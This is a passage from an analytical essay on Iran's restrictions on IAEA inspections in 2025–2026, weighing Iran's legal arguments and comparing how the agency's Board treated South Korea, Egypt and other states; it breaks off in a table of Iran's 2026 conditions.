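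The Cairo agreement set out procedures for inspecting every declared facility. It also provided for reports on the bombed facilities and the nuclear material in them, Grossi said in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. He presented the agreement as a way to reconcile the new Iranian law with Iran's existing obligations. It had no timetable, which Chatham House attributes to Iran's distrust of the IAEA. The agency said it had condemned attacks on Ukrainian and Iranian nuclear plants equally.

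Iran threatened to suspend cooperation if the sanctions returned. They returned on 28 September, but in October and November the agency carried out three inspections at Bushehr and seven at four other undamaged facilities in Tehran. Inspectors had still not seen any of the eight damaged facilities or the plant at Isfahan that Iran had not declared until June. On 19 November Grossi told the Board that restoring full inspections needed "more engagement", according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the Board adopted a resolution stating that Iran "must comply fully and without qualification" with its safeguards agreement, as quoted in Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo understanding terminated.

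Iran gave inspectors much the same access after the Cairo understanding ended as it had under it. It admitted them to four more undamaged facilities by late January 2026 and to two further locations in February. By then they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the June attacks, except a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Iran never provided the reports and visits to bombed sites that were the understanding's main addition. The agency could only watch the Isfahan tunnel complex, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, by satellite. It saw regular traffic at the entrance and asked to check what was inside, but Iran did not let it in.

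### Bushehr open, the bombed sites closed

The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, stopped all inspections. They resumed only at Bushehr, on 1–3 June. Iran kept inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory, although the June 2025 attacks had not damaged either. Access had previously depended on whether a site was damaged, but now almost every site except Bushehr was closed.

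A memorandum between President Trump and Pezeshkian on 17 June briefly seemed likely to change this. According to Tabnak, it envisaged a final agreement under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site with the agency watching. Vice President JD Vance announced on 22 June that inspectors would return. Baghaei denied it the next day, saying no visits to the damaged sites were planned, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026).

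The US and Iranian governments were describing different stages of the deal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said the memorandum required access, while Iran wanted to keep the key sites closed until a final deal. In The Sentinel's *Talk of IAEA inspectors’ access to bombed sites is false* (2026), parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said Iran's law of July 2025 forbade such visits. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran announced countermeasures later that month.

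Iran then added to its stated conditions. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, asked for an approved protocol for inspections in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November Gharibabadi demanded a permanent end to the war and acceptance of Iran's conditions. Two weeks later Eslami accused the agency of double standards and told it to condemn the attacks first, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The same article reports that Iran linked inspections to a final agreement and practical steps towards lifting sanctions.

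Unfairness and danger don't explain why Iran kept Bushehr open to inspectors while restricting access elsewhere, because both objections apply there too. The agency's alleged bias is as relevant at Bushehr as anywhere. Iran also reported attacks on the site four times in March and April 2026, and satellite pictures showed the agency that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged. Inspectors were inside the plant five weeks after the last reported attack. Iran has a practical interest in letting them in. Russia built the reactor and supplies its fuel, and Araghchi said in August 2025 that inspectors had to be present when the plant changed its fuel. In October 2026 they were preparing to verify spent fuel before Iran moved it to a new storage facility. Iran also has much less to hide at Bushehr than in the tunnels at Isfahan, and a visit to the plant tells Iran's enemies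 little about the uranium they most want to find.

### What decided access?

The timing of Iran's changes in access suggests that they were mostly bargaining. Iran reopened Parchin when it faced a referral, accepted sampling there as part of a deal that lifted sanctions, and signed the Cairo understanding while European governments were threatening to restore sanctions. It stopped applying the protocol after the 2006 referral and Code 3.1 after new sanctions. Israel's arsenal cannot explain these changes, since Israel was outside the treaty throughout. Pezeshkian's condition of July 2025 is even harder to reconcile with the idea that fairness decided the matter, because inspectors returned within two months without the correction he had demanded.

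*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes Iran's accusations against Grossi after the June 2025 attacks as a political counter-attack on the agency. That fits the bargaining explanation, though Iran had made similar complaints long before the attacks.

The timing of Iran's restrictions is also a reason to take the grievance seriously. Its officials could sincerely have regarded several of the events that led them to restrict access as unjust. The United States left the deal while Iran was complying with it, an assassination preceded the 2020 law, and Israel bombed inspected facilities the day after the Board's 2025 vote. A government that feels cheated may retaliate even when cooperation would serve it better, and refusing has often hurt Iran badly. It kept Parchin closed in 2012 as oil and banking sanctions tightened, and kept the bombed sites closed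 in 2026 despite a second referral and the threat of more attacks. The Stimson analyst finds both motives in the July 2025 law, describing it as a defence against aggression and a "calculated gambit" to change the terms of cooperation.

Iran may have refused access despite serious consequences because it thought the demands were unfair, because it wanted better terms, or because it had something to hide. Nobody outside the Iranian leadership can confidently separate these motives. The five arguments did not all have the same influence. Sanctions, votes and attacks explain the timing of Iran's policy changes better than any of the arguments do, but the sovereignty argument helps explain which measures Iran withdrew. Until 2025, it mostly cut measures it regarded as voluntary and left routine inspections under the 1974 agreement in place, even in 2006 and 2021, when it could have ended all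 access.

The comparison with Israel let Iran present each restriction as resistance to an unjust system and gave other governments a reason to sympathise, but it does not explain when Iran imposed the restrictions or which ones it chose. The comparison may also have made concessions harder to defend at home. After parliament wrote the grievance into law, Ghalibaf could cite that law against reopening the bombed sites, even though the Supreme National Security Council could still make exceptions and inspectors kept visiting Bushehr.

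## Does Israel's absence from the treaty release Iran from its duties?

Israel's absence from the NPT gives Iran no legal right to refuse inspectors, though it is grounds for a good complaint against other governments, especially the United States, Britain and Russia, which sponsored the 1995 resolution on the Middle East. Iran can press that complaint at the UN and at treaty conferences, or leave the treaty.

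### Consent

The usual reply to Iran is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, so Israel has no obligations under the NPT, but Iran must meet those it accepted when it ratified the treaty in 1970.

Iran's safeguards agreement is a separate treaty between Iran and the IAEA. No article in the text published by the IAEA makes Iran's duties depend on what another state accepts, and Article 26 keeps the agreement in force as long as Iran is a party to the NPT.

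Some governments at the time made their treaty duties depend on other states joining. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, would bind a state only once every state in the region had joined and other requirements were met, unless that state waived these conditions. Brazil ratified it in 1968 without a waiver, and the treaty did not bind Brazil until 1994. Iran attached no such condition to its safeguards agreement, although it was already worried about nuclear weapons in its region. In 1974, the year the agreement took effect, Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East to the UN General Assembly (Roscini 2014).

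### Sovereign equality and Resolution 487

Iran's defenders can cite the IAEA's own Statute. Article IV bases the agency on the "sovereign equality of all its members", and Article III requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states. Israel is also a member, so they can argue that two equal members should not face such different inspections.

Sovereign equality, however, gives each state the same freedom to decide which agreements to sign, so states that decide differently have different duties. The Statute supports this reading, because Article III makes respect for sovereign rights subject to the agreements that states conclude with the agency, and Article IV requires members to fulfil their obligations in good faith.

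A 1981 Security Council resolution gives Iran's argument stronger support. On 7 June that year, Israel bombed a nuclear research centre in Iraq, an NPT member whose nuclear activities were under inspection. Twelve days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the attack and called upon Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards". All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for it, according to the Council's voting record. The Council made this demand while noting that Israel had not joined the NPT. Grossi's answer that Israel is not a party therefore explains why his inspectors cannot go to Dimona, but it does not show that other governments should not ask Israel to admit them.

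Lawyers usually read "calls upon" as a recommendation, and the Security Council did not invoke its power to issue binding orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The General Assembly seems to have taken the call more seriously. In *Resolution 41/12* of 1986, it expressed concern at Israel's "refusal to comply", a phrase normally used of a duty.

Iran's critics do not always read the phrase "calls upon" consistently. The Congressional Research Service lists ratification of the Additional Protocol among the things that Security Council resolutions "required" of Iran. But in resolution 1929 the Council only "calls upon" Iran to ratify it, while issuing real orders on other matters. Anyone who reads "calls upon" as an order to Iran but as advice to Israel is applying a double standard.

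Even if Resolution 487 bound Israel, it would not permit Iran to refuse inspectors. The Council stressed that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had found them satisfactorily applied. A state that refuses inspectors cannot easily claim the sympathy the Council showed Iraq.

### What the resolution of 1995 bought

Iran's claim of a broken bargain depends on a link between the treaty's indefinite extension and the resolution on the Middle East. The political link is well documented. Roscini describes the resolution as part of a package deal for Arab support, and Selezneva (2025) also includes it in the package. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, the extension would not have passed without a vote if the members had ignored the issue.

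The resolution was a concession made to avoid a vote, not to secure the extension itself, which under Article X needed only a majority of the members. Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, and 175 members were at the conference. Iran had joined Indonesia and others in sponsoring a rival proposal for renewable periods of 25 years, but by joining the treaty it had accepted that a majority could decide. Avoiding a vote still mattered a great deal. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that without the rest of the package the extension might quickly have "become politically undone".

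Several governments failed to make Israel's accession a condition of the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Egypt had suggested that it would not support an indefinite extension unless Israel agreed to join, according to the Washington Institute's *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (1995). Fourteen Arab states, including Egypt, submitted their own draft resolution on the region but did not pursue it, according to the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document Part I* (1995). The conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) covers the debate on 11 May. Syria said it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined, and Jordan regretted that the resolution did not plainly call on Israel to do so.

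Iran's delegate, Nasseri, told the same meeting that the outcome was a "conditional indefinite extension". This is the best evidence from the time that Iran saw a bargain then and did not invent one later. But he tied the condition to two other decisions adopted that day, one on reviewing the treaty and one on principles for disarmament and non-proliferation. The principles do urge states with uninspected nuclear facilities to join the treaty, and Nasseri argued that members must now demand comprehensive safeguards of Israel. He separately supported the general thrust of the Middle East resolution, with reservations about its references to the peace process.

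Nasseri expected the members to assess the commitments rigorously at later conferences. He also said that every member should be committed to carrying out the treaty "without any reservations", and that the IAEA was the competent authority on compliance with safeguards agreements. He did not say that Iran could stop performing its own duties if the others failed to perform theirs. Iran's position in 1995 was therefore much closer to demanding that Israel be inspected too than to claiming a right to refuse inspections.

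The resolution's legal force was already in dispute at the conference. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, dismissed the argument over what was legally or politically binding, according to the Acronym Institute. The resolution did not amend the treaty, which has its own amendment procedure. The best argument for its legal force is that the parties were agreeing on how to apply the treaty, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take such agreements into account.

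Later conferences treated the commitment as still in force. The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) states that the resolution remains valid, a view the European Union repeats. A 2018 General Assembly decision, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), refers to the three sponsors' "responsibility for the implementation". The resolution is probably best understood as a serious political commitment that also has some weight in interpreting the NPT.

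### Has anyone committed a material breach?

Iran could try to turn this commitment into a legal excuse through Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets states suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Iran never ratified the convention, but lawyers generally accept much of Article 60 as customary law.

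Israel made no commitments in 1995, so only the treaty's members could have breached those made that year. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995) calls on all parties to the treaty, "and in particular the nuclear-weapon States", to "exert their utmost efforts" towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. If any of them did not, the resolution's three sponsors are the most plausible candidates.

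Failing to get a result does not easily break a promise of effort, so Iran would have to show that these governments barely tried. It has some evidence. According to the United Nations (2015), the members voiced concern in 2010 at the lack of progress, which most of them considered seriously damaging. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a final document that would have set a deadline for a conference on the zone. The three governments could answer that the plan was unworkable without Israel's agreement, and that "utmost efforts" does not oblige a government to accept every proposal.

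Scholars disagree in a similar way about the treaty's promise of disarmament. Daniel Joyner, an American international lawyer, argues in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011) that the nuclear-weapon states have put non-proliferation ahead of disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy, although the treaty's bargain covered all three. The neglected 1995 resolution fits that pattern. Christopher Ford, then a US official, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that the treaty's disarmament article requires only good-faith efforts to negotiate. If the resolution works the same way, a government that tried and failed has not breached it. Joyner's reading better explains why many members feel cheated, but it doesn't settle what a cheated member may do in response.

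Article 60 offers three remedies, and none fits Iran's case well:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. They have not done so.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Iran could perhaps suspend some duties towards the United States, but inspection is not a service that it performs for the United States.
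- Any party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as the example, since one member's secret weapons can endanger all the others.

The last of these is Iran's best option. But most analysts believe Israel already had the bomb when Iran ratified the NPT, so the failure to bring Israel into the treaty left Iran's position much as it was. Iran could answer that its position did change in 1995, when it lost the chance to let the treaty lapse. It did give that up, though it kept the right to withdraw.

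Iran would also face the objection that it waited too long. A state can lose the right to invoke a breach if it knows of the breach and keeps treating the treaty as fully in force. Iran's three decades of protest help its case, but it continued to claim the benefits of membership and has denied suspending any safeguards obligation.

Even a successful argument under Article 60 would leave the safeguards agreement in force. Suspending duties under the NPT would not end Iran's membership in the treaty, and the agreement lasts as long as Iran is a member. Since the IAEA was not part of the 1995 bargain, Iran could suspend the agreement for breach only by showing that the agency had broken its own duties to Iran, for example by leaking confidential information in violation of Article 5 of the agreement. Iran could take such a dispute to arbitration, but Israel's arsenal would be irrelevant to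 it.

### The North Korean precedent

A member that finds the treaty's terms intolerable can withdraw under Article X. It must decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests, then give three months' notice with a statement of those events. Israel's absence would be a weak reason for Iran to give, since Israel has been outside the treaty for as long as Iran has been a member. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites would be a much stronger reason.

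North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that North Korea had not declared. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American and South Korean military exercises and accusing the agency of partiality. Russia, Britain and the United States, which formally keep the treaty's records, questioned whether these were extraordinary events under Article X. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day.

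Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls North Korea's exit illegal because the country did not give proper notice. The treaty guide *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) does not count North Korea as a member, but the treaty's members have never settled the country's status. The case resembles Iran's complaint about partiality more than its comparison with Israel. North Korea had refused the inspection before it gave notice, and the IAEA did not accept partiality as an excuse. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks.

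In *War on Iran has triggered a fundamental crisis of trust*, the former Iranian negotiator Mousavian (2026) writes instead that the contrast between North Korea and Iran strengthens the perception that a deterrent protects a state better than compliance does. Like Akhoundi's warning about smaller nations, this could explain why Iran might leave the treaty, but not why it could stay and refuse inspectors.

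### Iran's withdrawal bills

Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, introduced a bill to withdraw from the treaty on 28 March 2026, a month into the second war. The bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Flatoff notes that even if parliament passed it, the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could veto it.

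Other bills followed. Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted one for urgent treatment in September, and Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) covers the push. According to the Egyptian news site Veto Gate, he argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. In the same article, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, of parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from more senior officials. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could be harmful.

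By late October, members of parliament had registered ten proposals to withdraw from the NPT, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. A member of parliament's presiding board had said on 4 October that withdrawal was on the agenda, but on 1 November several members were still asking for the bills to be added to it, according to Mehr News Agency. The debate continued in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

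Iranian lawmaker Abolfazl Zohrevand said on 21 November that the attacks had already "pushed" Iran out of the treaty and that it did not need to make any further announcement, according to TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*. But under Article X, membership ends three months after a state gives notice, and Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force until then. Leaving would not necessarily end all of Iran's duties either, because any valid Security Council orders to Iran rest on the UN Charter, and Iran would remain responsible for breaches it had committed as a member.

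The Iranian government takes a more conventional view than Zohrevand. Baghaei said in October that Iran would follow its treaty obligations as long as it remained a member, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, as saying on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the state's leadership decided to leave. The leadership had not yet made that decision.

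## Has the agency treated comparable members alike?

Even without Israel, Iran could base its charge of partiality on South Korea and Egypt. Both belong to the NPT, so Grossi cannot answer these cases by saying that the states never joined the treaty. Both signed the same kind of safeguards agreement as Iran and failed for years to declare nuclear work, yet the Board never found either in non-compliance.

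From 1991 to 2011 the Board found six members in non-compliance and dealt with South Korea and Egypt without such a finding. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) traces all eight cases. Many of the quantities come from *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009). Goldschmidt ran the agency's safeguards department when the South Korean and Egyptian cases arose. Uranium hexafluoride is the gas that centrifuges enrich, and uranium tetrafluoride is the compound made one step earlier.

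| Member | Undeclared activity and quantity | Years hidden | Cooperation after discovery | Non-compliance found? | Reported to the Council? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Weapons programme with enrichment and a few grams of separated plutonium | Until its defeat in the 1991 war | Poor, under special powers from the Council | Yes, 1991 | Yes, though the Council already had the case |
| Romania | 100 milligrams of plutonium | 1985–1992 | Full: a new government came forward | Yes, 1992 | Yes, for information only |
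| North Korea | More plutonium work than it declared, amount never established | Less than a year after its first declaration | Refused a special inspection | Yes, 1993 | Yes |
| Libya | Enrichment programme, weapon designs, about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | More than a decade, to 2003 | Full: it gave up the programme | Yes, 2004 | Yes, for information only |
| South Korea | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, 0.7 grams of plutonium, about 154 kilograms of uranium metal | 1982–2004 | Active from August 2004, after earlier refusals | No | No |
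| Egypt | 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent, irradiation experiments | More than 20 years, to 2004 | Good | No | No |
| Syria | A building that was "very likely" a reactor, not yet running | Until Israel bombed it in 2007 | One visit to the site, then refusals | Yes, 2011 | Yes |
| Iran | Centrifuge tests with 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride; experiments with about 830 kilograms of other uranium materials | Many years, to 2003 | Partial and often interrupted | Yes, 2005 and 2025 | Yes, 2006 and 2026 |

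### South Korea's milligrams

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at its Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000, using lasers to separate the isotopes in vaporised metal. They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The enrichment peaked at 77 per cent but averaged 10.2 per cent, so the product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms the agency uses as its benchmark for a weapon.

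The inspectors accepted that this was laboratory work, but they also learned that the institute had carried out at least ten experiments related to laser enrichment between 1993 and 2000. In the 1980s South Korea had made about 154 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, some of which was used in the laser tests. In 1982 scientists in Seoul had dissolved uranium from a research reactor to study how to separate plutonium. The uranium contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and South Korea thought that less than 40 milligrams had ended up in the solution. A bomb core takes seven to ten kilograms of plutonium, according to Dawn.

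South Korea was less forthcoming than its August declaration suggests. Inspectors found traces of plutonium in samples from the Seoul site in November 1997. When the agency raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. It admitted the experiment only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the result. Its 1982 accounts listed the uranium as still in the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it.

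South Korea refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. When it admitted them in March 2004, it did not let them take samples and repeated that the laser programme used no nuclear material. It may have been within its rights to refuse the first two visits, because the agency had requested them as a "transparency measure". Iran has often relied on the same distinction between voluntary and compulsory access.

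South Korea admitted the enrichment experiments in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had taken effect there in February 2004. The government said it had discovered the experiments only that June and had never authorised them. The institute's president had authorised them, and about 14 scientists took part.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, called the unreported work "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed, but on 26 November 2004 it closed its discussion with a statement by the chair and did not vote on a resolution. In the statement (IAEA, 2004), the chair noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. Inspectors had not finished their work and could not confirm, for example, how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because it had dismantled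 the laboratories in 1994. The agency did not conclude until its 2007 review that all South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### Was Iran's case worse?

The agency issued its reports on South Korea and Iran in the same week of November 2004. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had admitted to everything Iran was found to have done up to 2003, and that South Korea alone had enriched uranium to a level that made sense only for weapons.

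The comparison with South Korea goes too far. The 77 per cent peak shows how well South Korea's lasers worked, but they produced only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, too little for a weapon, and Iran has since enriched hundreds of kilograms to 60 per cent. Iran was also building a large centrifuge plant at Natanz, while South Korea had dismantled its laser equipment. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, compares seven of the cases and finds an intention to scale up production in Iran but not in South Korea or Egypt. This difference in scale and plans is the best justification for treating Iran more severely.

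Duration is a poor reason for treating Iran differently from South Korea, whose unreported work stretched over 18 years. South Korea's openness only partly justifies the difference. Carlson records no obstruction of inspectors there, but this is generous, because the government still would not acknowledge its plutonium experiment two years after inspectors had found traces of it. From August 2004, however, South Korea cooperated far better than Iran did.

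When the Board closed the South Korean case, it had not yet found Iran in non-compliance either. ElBaradei had reported Iran's breaches in November 2003, and Carlson thinks it was already clear then that they amounted to non-compliance. The Board waited until September 2005 to make that finding so that Britain, France and Germany could negotiate with Iran. Iran therefore benefited from political restraint for almost two years, even though its programme was much larger than South Korea's.

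Politics helped South Korea too. Findlay reports that officials on the US State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, and that South Korea lobbied hard in Washington. At the Board, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council. Goldschmidt adds that South Korea was taking part in the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, so reporting it to the Council would have been embarrassing.

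Romania is a better comparison than Iran for anyone who suspects that the agency favoured South Korea. Romania had separated 100 milligrams of plutonium and came forward without being asked, yet the Board still reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes". The Board used the same mild procedure for Libya, and no sanctions followed. Eight months later it could have done the same for South Korea but chose not to. One difference is that Romania's new government wanted the matter exposed, in ElBaradei's view to discredit the fallen dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. South Korea fought to avoid a report, but its wish to escape embarrassment was not a good reason to spare it.

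Syria, an ally of Iran, benefited from leniency as American allies did. It refused to let inspectors return to the bombed site after June 2008, and the Board did not act until 2011. According to Findlay, ElBaradei suspected that Western governments were holding back because they hoped to draw Syria away from Iran.

### Egypt's uranium and its unexplained particles

The Egyptian case began when the agency's staff noticed scientific publications describing nuclear work that Egypt had not reported. Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium and thorium, and its scientists had irradiated small amounts of both and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories between 1990 and 2003. They did not separate any plutonium. In February 2005 ElBaradei called Egypt's repeated failures "a matter of concern", and the Board again made no finding.

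Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations for small research quantities of nuclear material. Goldschmidt considers this a weak excuse and notes that the Board did not treat Iran's undeclared tests with 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride as trivial. But he accepts that the cases are very different, because he sees no sign of military involvement or systematic concealment in Egypt or South Korea. ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, blamed sloppiness and poor oversight. The case was delicate because he was Egyptian, though Egypt's government had not supported his candidacy for the post.

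A later case in Egypt gives Iran a closer parallel to the 2025 finding on Iran. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, Egypt's nuclear research centre. Egypt believed they had arrived on contaminated transport containers. The agency could not identify the source, and Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards, wrote in 2010 that the question was still open. During a quarrel with Egypt's ambassador, ElBaradei threatened to take the matter to the Board, but he never submitted a special report on it. The agency reported the particles only in its annual safeguards review.

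Iran's unexplained particles came from undeclared places, while Egypt's came from a known research centre. That difference justifies treating Iran more strictly, but it is a weaker reason for never giving the Board a full report on Egypt's particles.

### A term without a definition

The Board can reach such different outcomes partly because non-compliance still has no agreed definition. The term comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, under which inspectors report "any non-compliance" to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board "shall" then report the non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. Neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements use the term.

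According to Alvira, the agency's 2022 glossary, which has no legal status, defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement. South Korea and Egypt fit that definition, but so does a government that files a minor report late. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, therefore reserves the term for a material breach, one serious enough to concern the Council. In his view, refusing to cooperate can qualify even if the agency never proves that material went to weapons.

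Carlson believes that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. The agency's lawyers concluded in 2003 that the Board has a choice, because safeguards agreements provide only that it "may" report when the agency cannot rule out diversion. Carlson answers that the drafters meant "may" to let the Board act on strong suspicion, not to let it leave a finding unreported. If he is right, the Board can spare a state from being reported only by avoiding a finding of non-compliance, as it did with South Korea and Egypt.

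In 2003, legal advisers told the director general that he need not use the term "non-compliance". He wrote of a "breach" by Iran and Libya and of "failures" to report by South Korea and Egypt. Iran later argued that its 2006 referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never found it in non-compliance. Goldschmidt replies that the inspectors had not used the term for Libya either, and the Board reported Libya anyway.

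Experts even disagree about whether a member found in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement has also breached the NPT. Carlson argued in 2009 that such non-compliance violates Article III of the treaty. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that Article III obliges a member to conclude a safeguards agreement but does not make each breach of that agreement a breach of the treaty.

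### Goldschmidt's rule and Carlson's questions

Goldschmidt proposes that any special report the director general sends the Board on one state's safeguards problems should count as a report of non-compliance unless it states otherwise. The Board could still decide that the circumstances did not warrant a formal finding. He also wants the Board to retroactively find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, praise their cooperation, and notify the Security Council for information only.

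He anticipates the objection that the agency's staff would then hide awkward cases in the annual safeguards review, whose full text is confidential. He thinks they would not risk their credibility by hiding something that later proved serious. The agency's handling of Egypt's particles suggests the objection is reasonable.

Carlson calls Goldschmidt's approach "rigid" and warns that it could send the Council cases with no bearing on international peace. He would have the Board ask the same questions each time:

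- Did nuclear material go to weapons, or to a purpose the state cannot explain?
- Did the hidden work involve enrichment, plutonium separation or material usable in a bomb, and did the state plan to expand it?
- Do the breaches form a pattern, and did the state obstruct inspectors?
- What is its wider record on safeguards and non-proliferation?

If a state's failure to declare was significant, the state would have to show that its purpose was peaceful. Australia suggested guidelines of this kind in 2004, during the South Korean and Egyptian cases, but the Board had not adopted any by 2009. Findlay doubts that any wording would settle the borderline cases. He would let the Board keep its discretion but have it report every case to the Security Council, at least for information.

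Carlson is right that the Board needs to use judgement, but his questions let a state's friends judge it leniently. Under Goldschmidt's rule, they would at least have to defend an exception publicly. Iran gains little from either proposal, because Goldschmidt would count South Korea and Egypt as violators too, and both he and Carlson would still count Iran as one.

### India's trade and Australia's submarines

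Critics of the non-proliferation system also cite two exceptions that do not involve hidden nuclear work. The first came in September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinate nuclear export controls, exempted India from one of its main rules, which required buyers outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear activities under inspection. India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. It opened the plants it listed as civilian to inspectors but kept its military ones closed.

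The waiver supports the complaint that states can benefit from staying outside the NPT. The suppliers' group, led by the United States, chose to give India a benefit that other states had to accept comprehensive safeguards to obtain. That choice is harder to defend than Israel's freedom from inspection, because no government could make Israel sign the treaty. But the waiver does not show that the IAEA treats members unequally, since India is not a party to the NPT and the suppliers' group is a separate body.

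The other exception concerns Australia, which does belong to the NPT. Under the AUKUS plan, announced in 2021, the United States and Britain are to help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Carlson explains that paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from standard inspection for a military use that the treaty does not ban, such as propelling a ship. The state must inform the agency and arrange for normal safeguards to resume afterwards. In 2009 Carlson noted that no such case had yet arisen.

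Critics object that Australia, an American ally, could keep bomb-usable material outside routine inspections while Iran faces demands to account for every kilogram. Australia's defenders answer that the reactors will arrive as sealed units, that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and that it has the Additional Protocol in force. Australia also announced its plan years in advance, whereas the Board's complaint against Iran was about work Iran had hidden.

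Iran's safeguards agreement contains the same paragraph, so the written rule does not favour Australia. The Board could still apply it unequally by accepting looser terms from Australia than from others. Brazil, which is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, would be a fairer comparison than Iran because the Board has never found Brazil in non-compliance.

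## Does the bombing of inspected sites justify refusing access?

The attacks of June 2025 and 2026 justified keeping inspectors away from Iranian sites while the bombing lasted, and perhaps for some time afterwards at badly damaged sites. The attacks do not justify withholding reports on the uranium for well over a year, or closing sites until the United States and Israel stop making threats. Iran has better grounds to worry that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets, because American intelligence exploited UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

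### What Iran asked for in 2026

The bombing changed Iran's main argument for refusing access from unfairness to danger. Officials still spoke of "double standards" but often meant something different. On 29 November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused the IAEA of double standards for wanting to enter attacked sites while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on nuclear sites*. His reported remarks did not mention Israel's nuclear weapons.

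Eslami also said Iran had no problem readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. He called the closure a wartime security measure. But Iran had taken much the same position before the second war began. On 2 February it wrote to the IAEA that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. It added conditions later that year.

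| When in 2026 | Condition | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| February | An end to threats | The United States and Israel |
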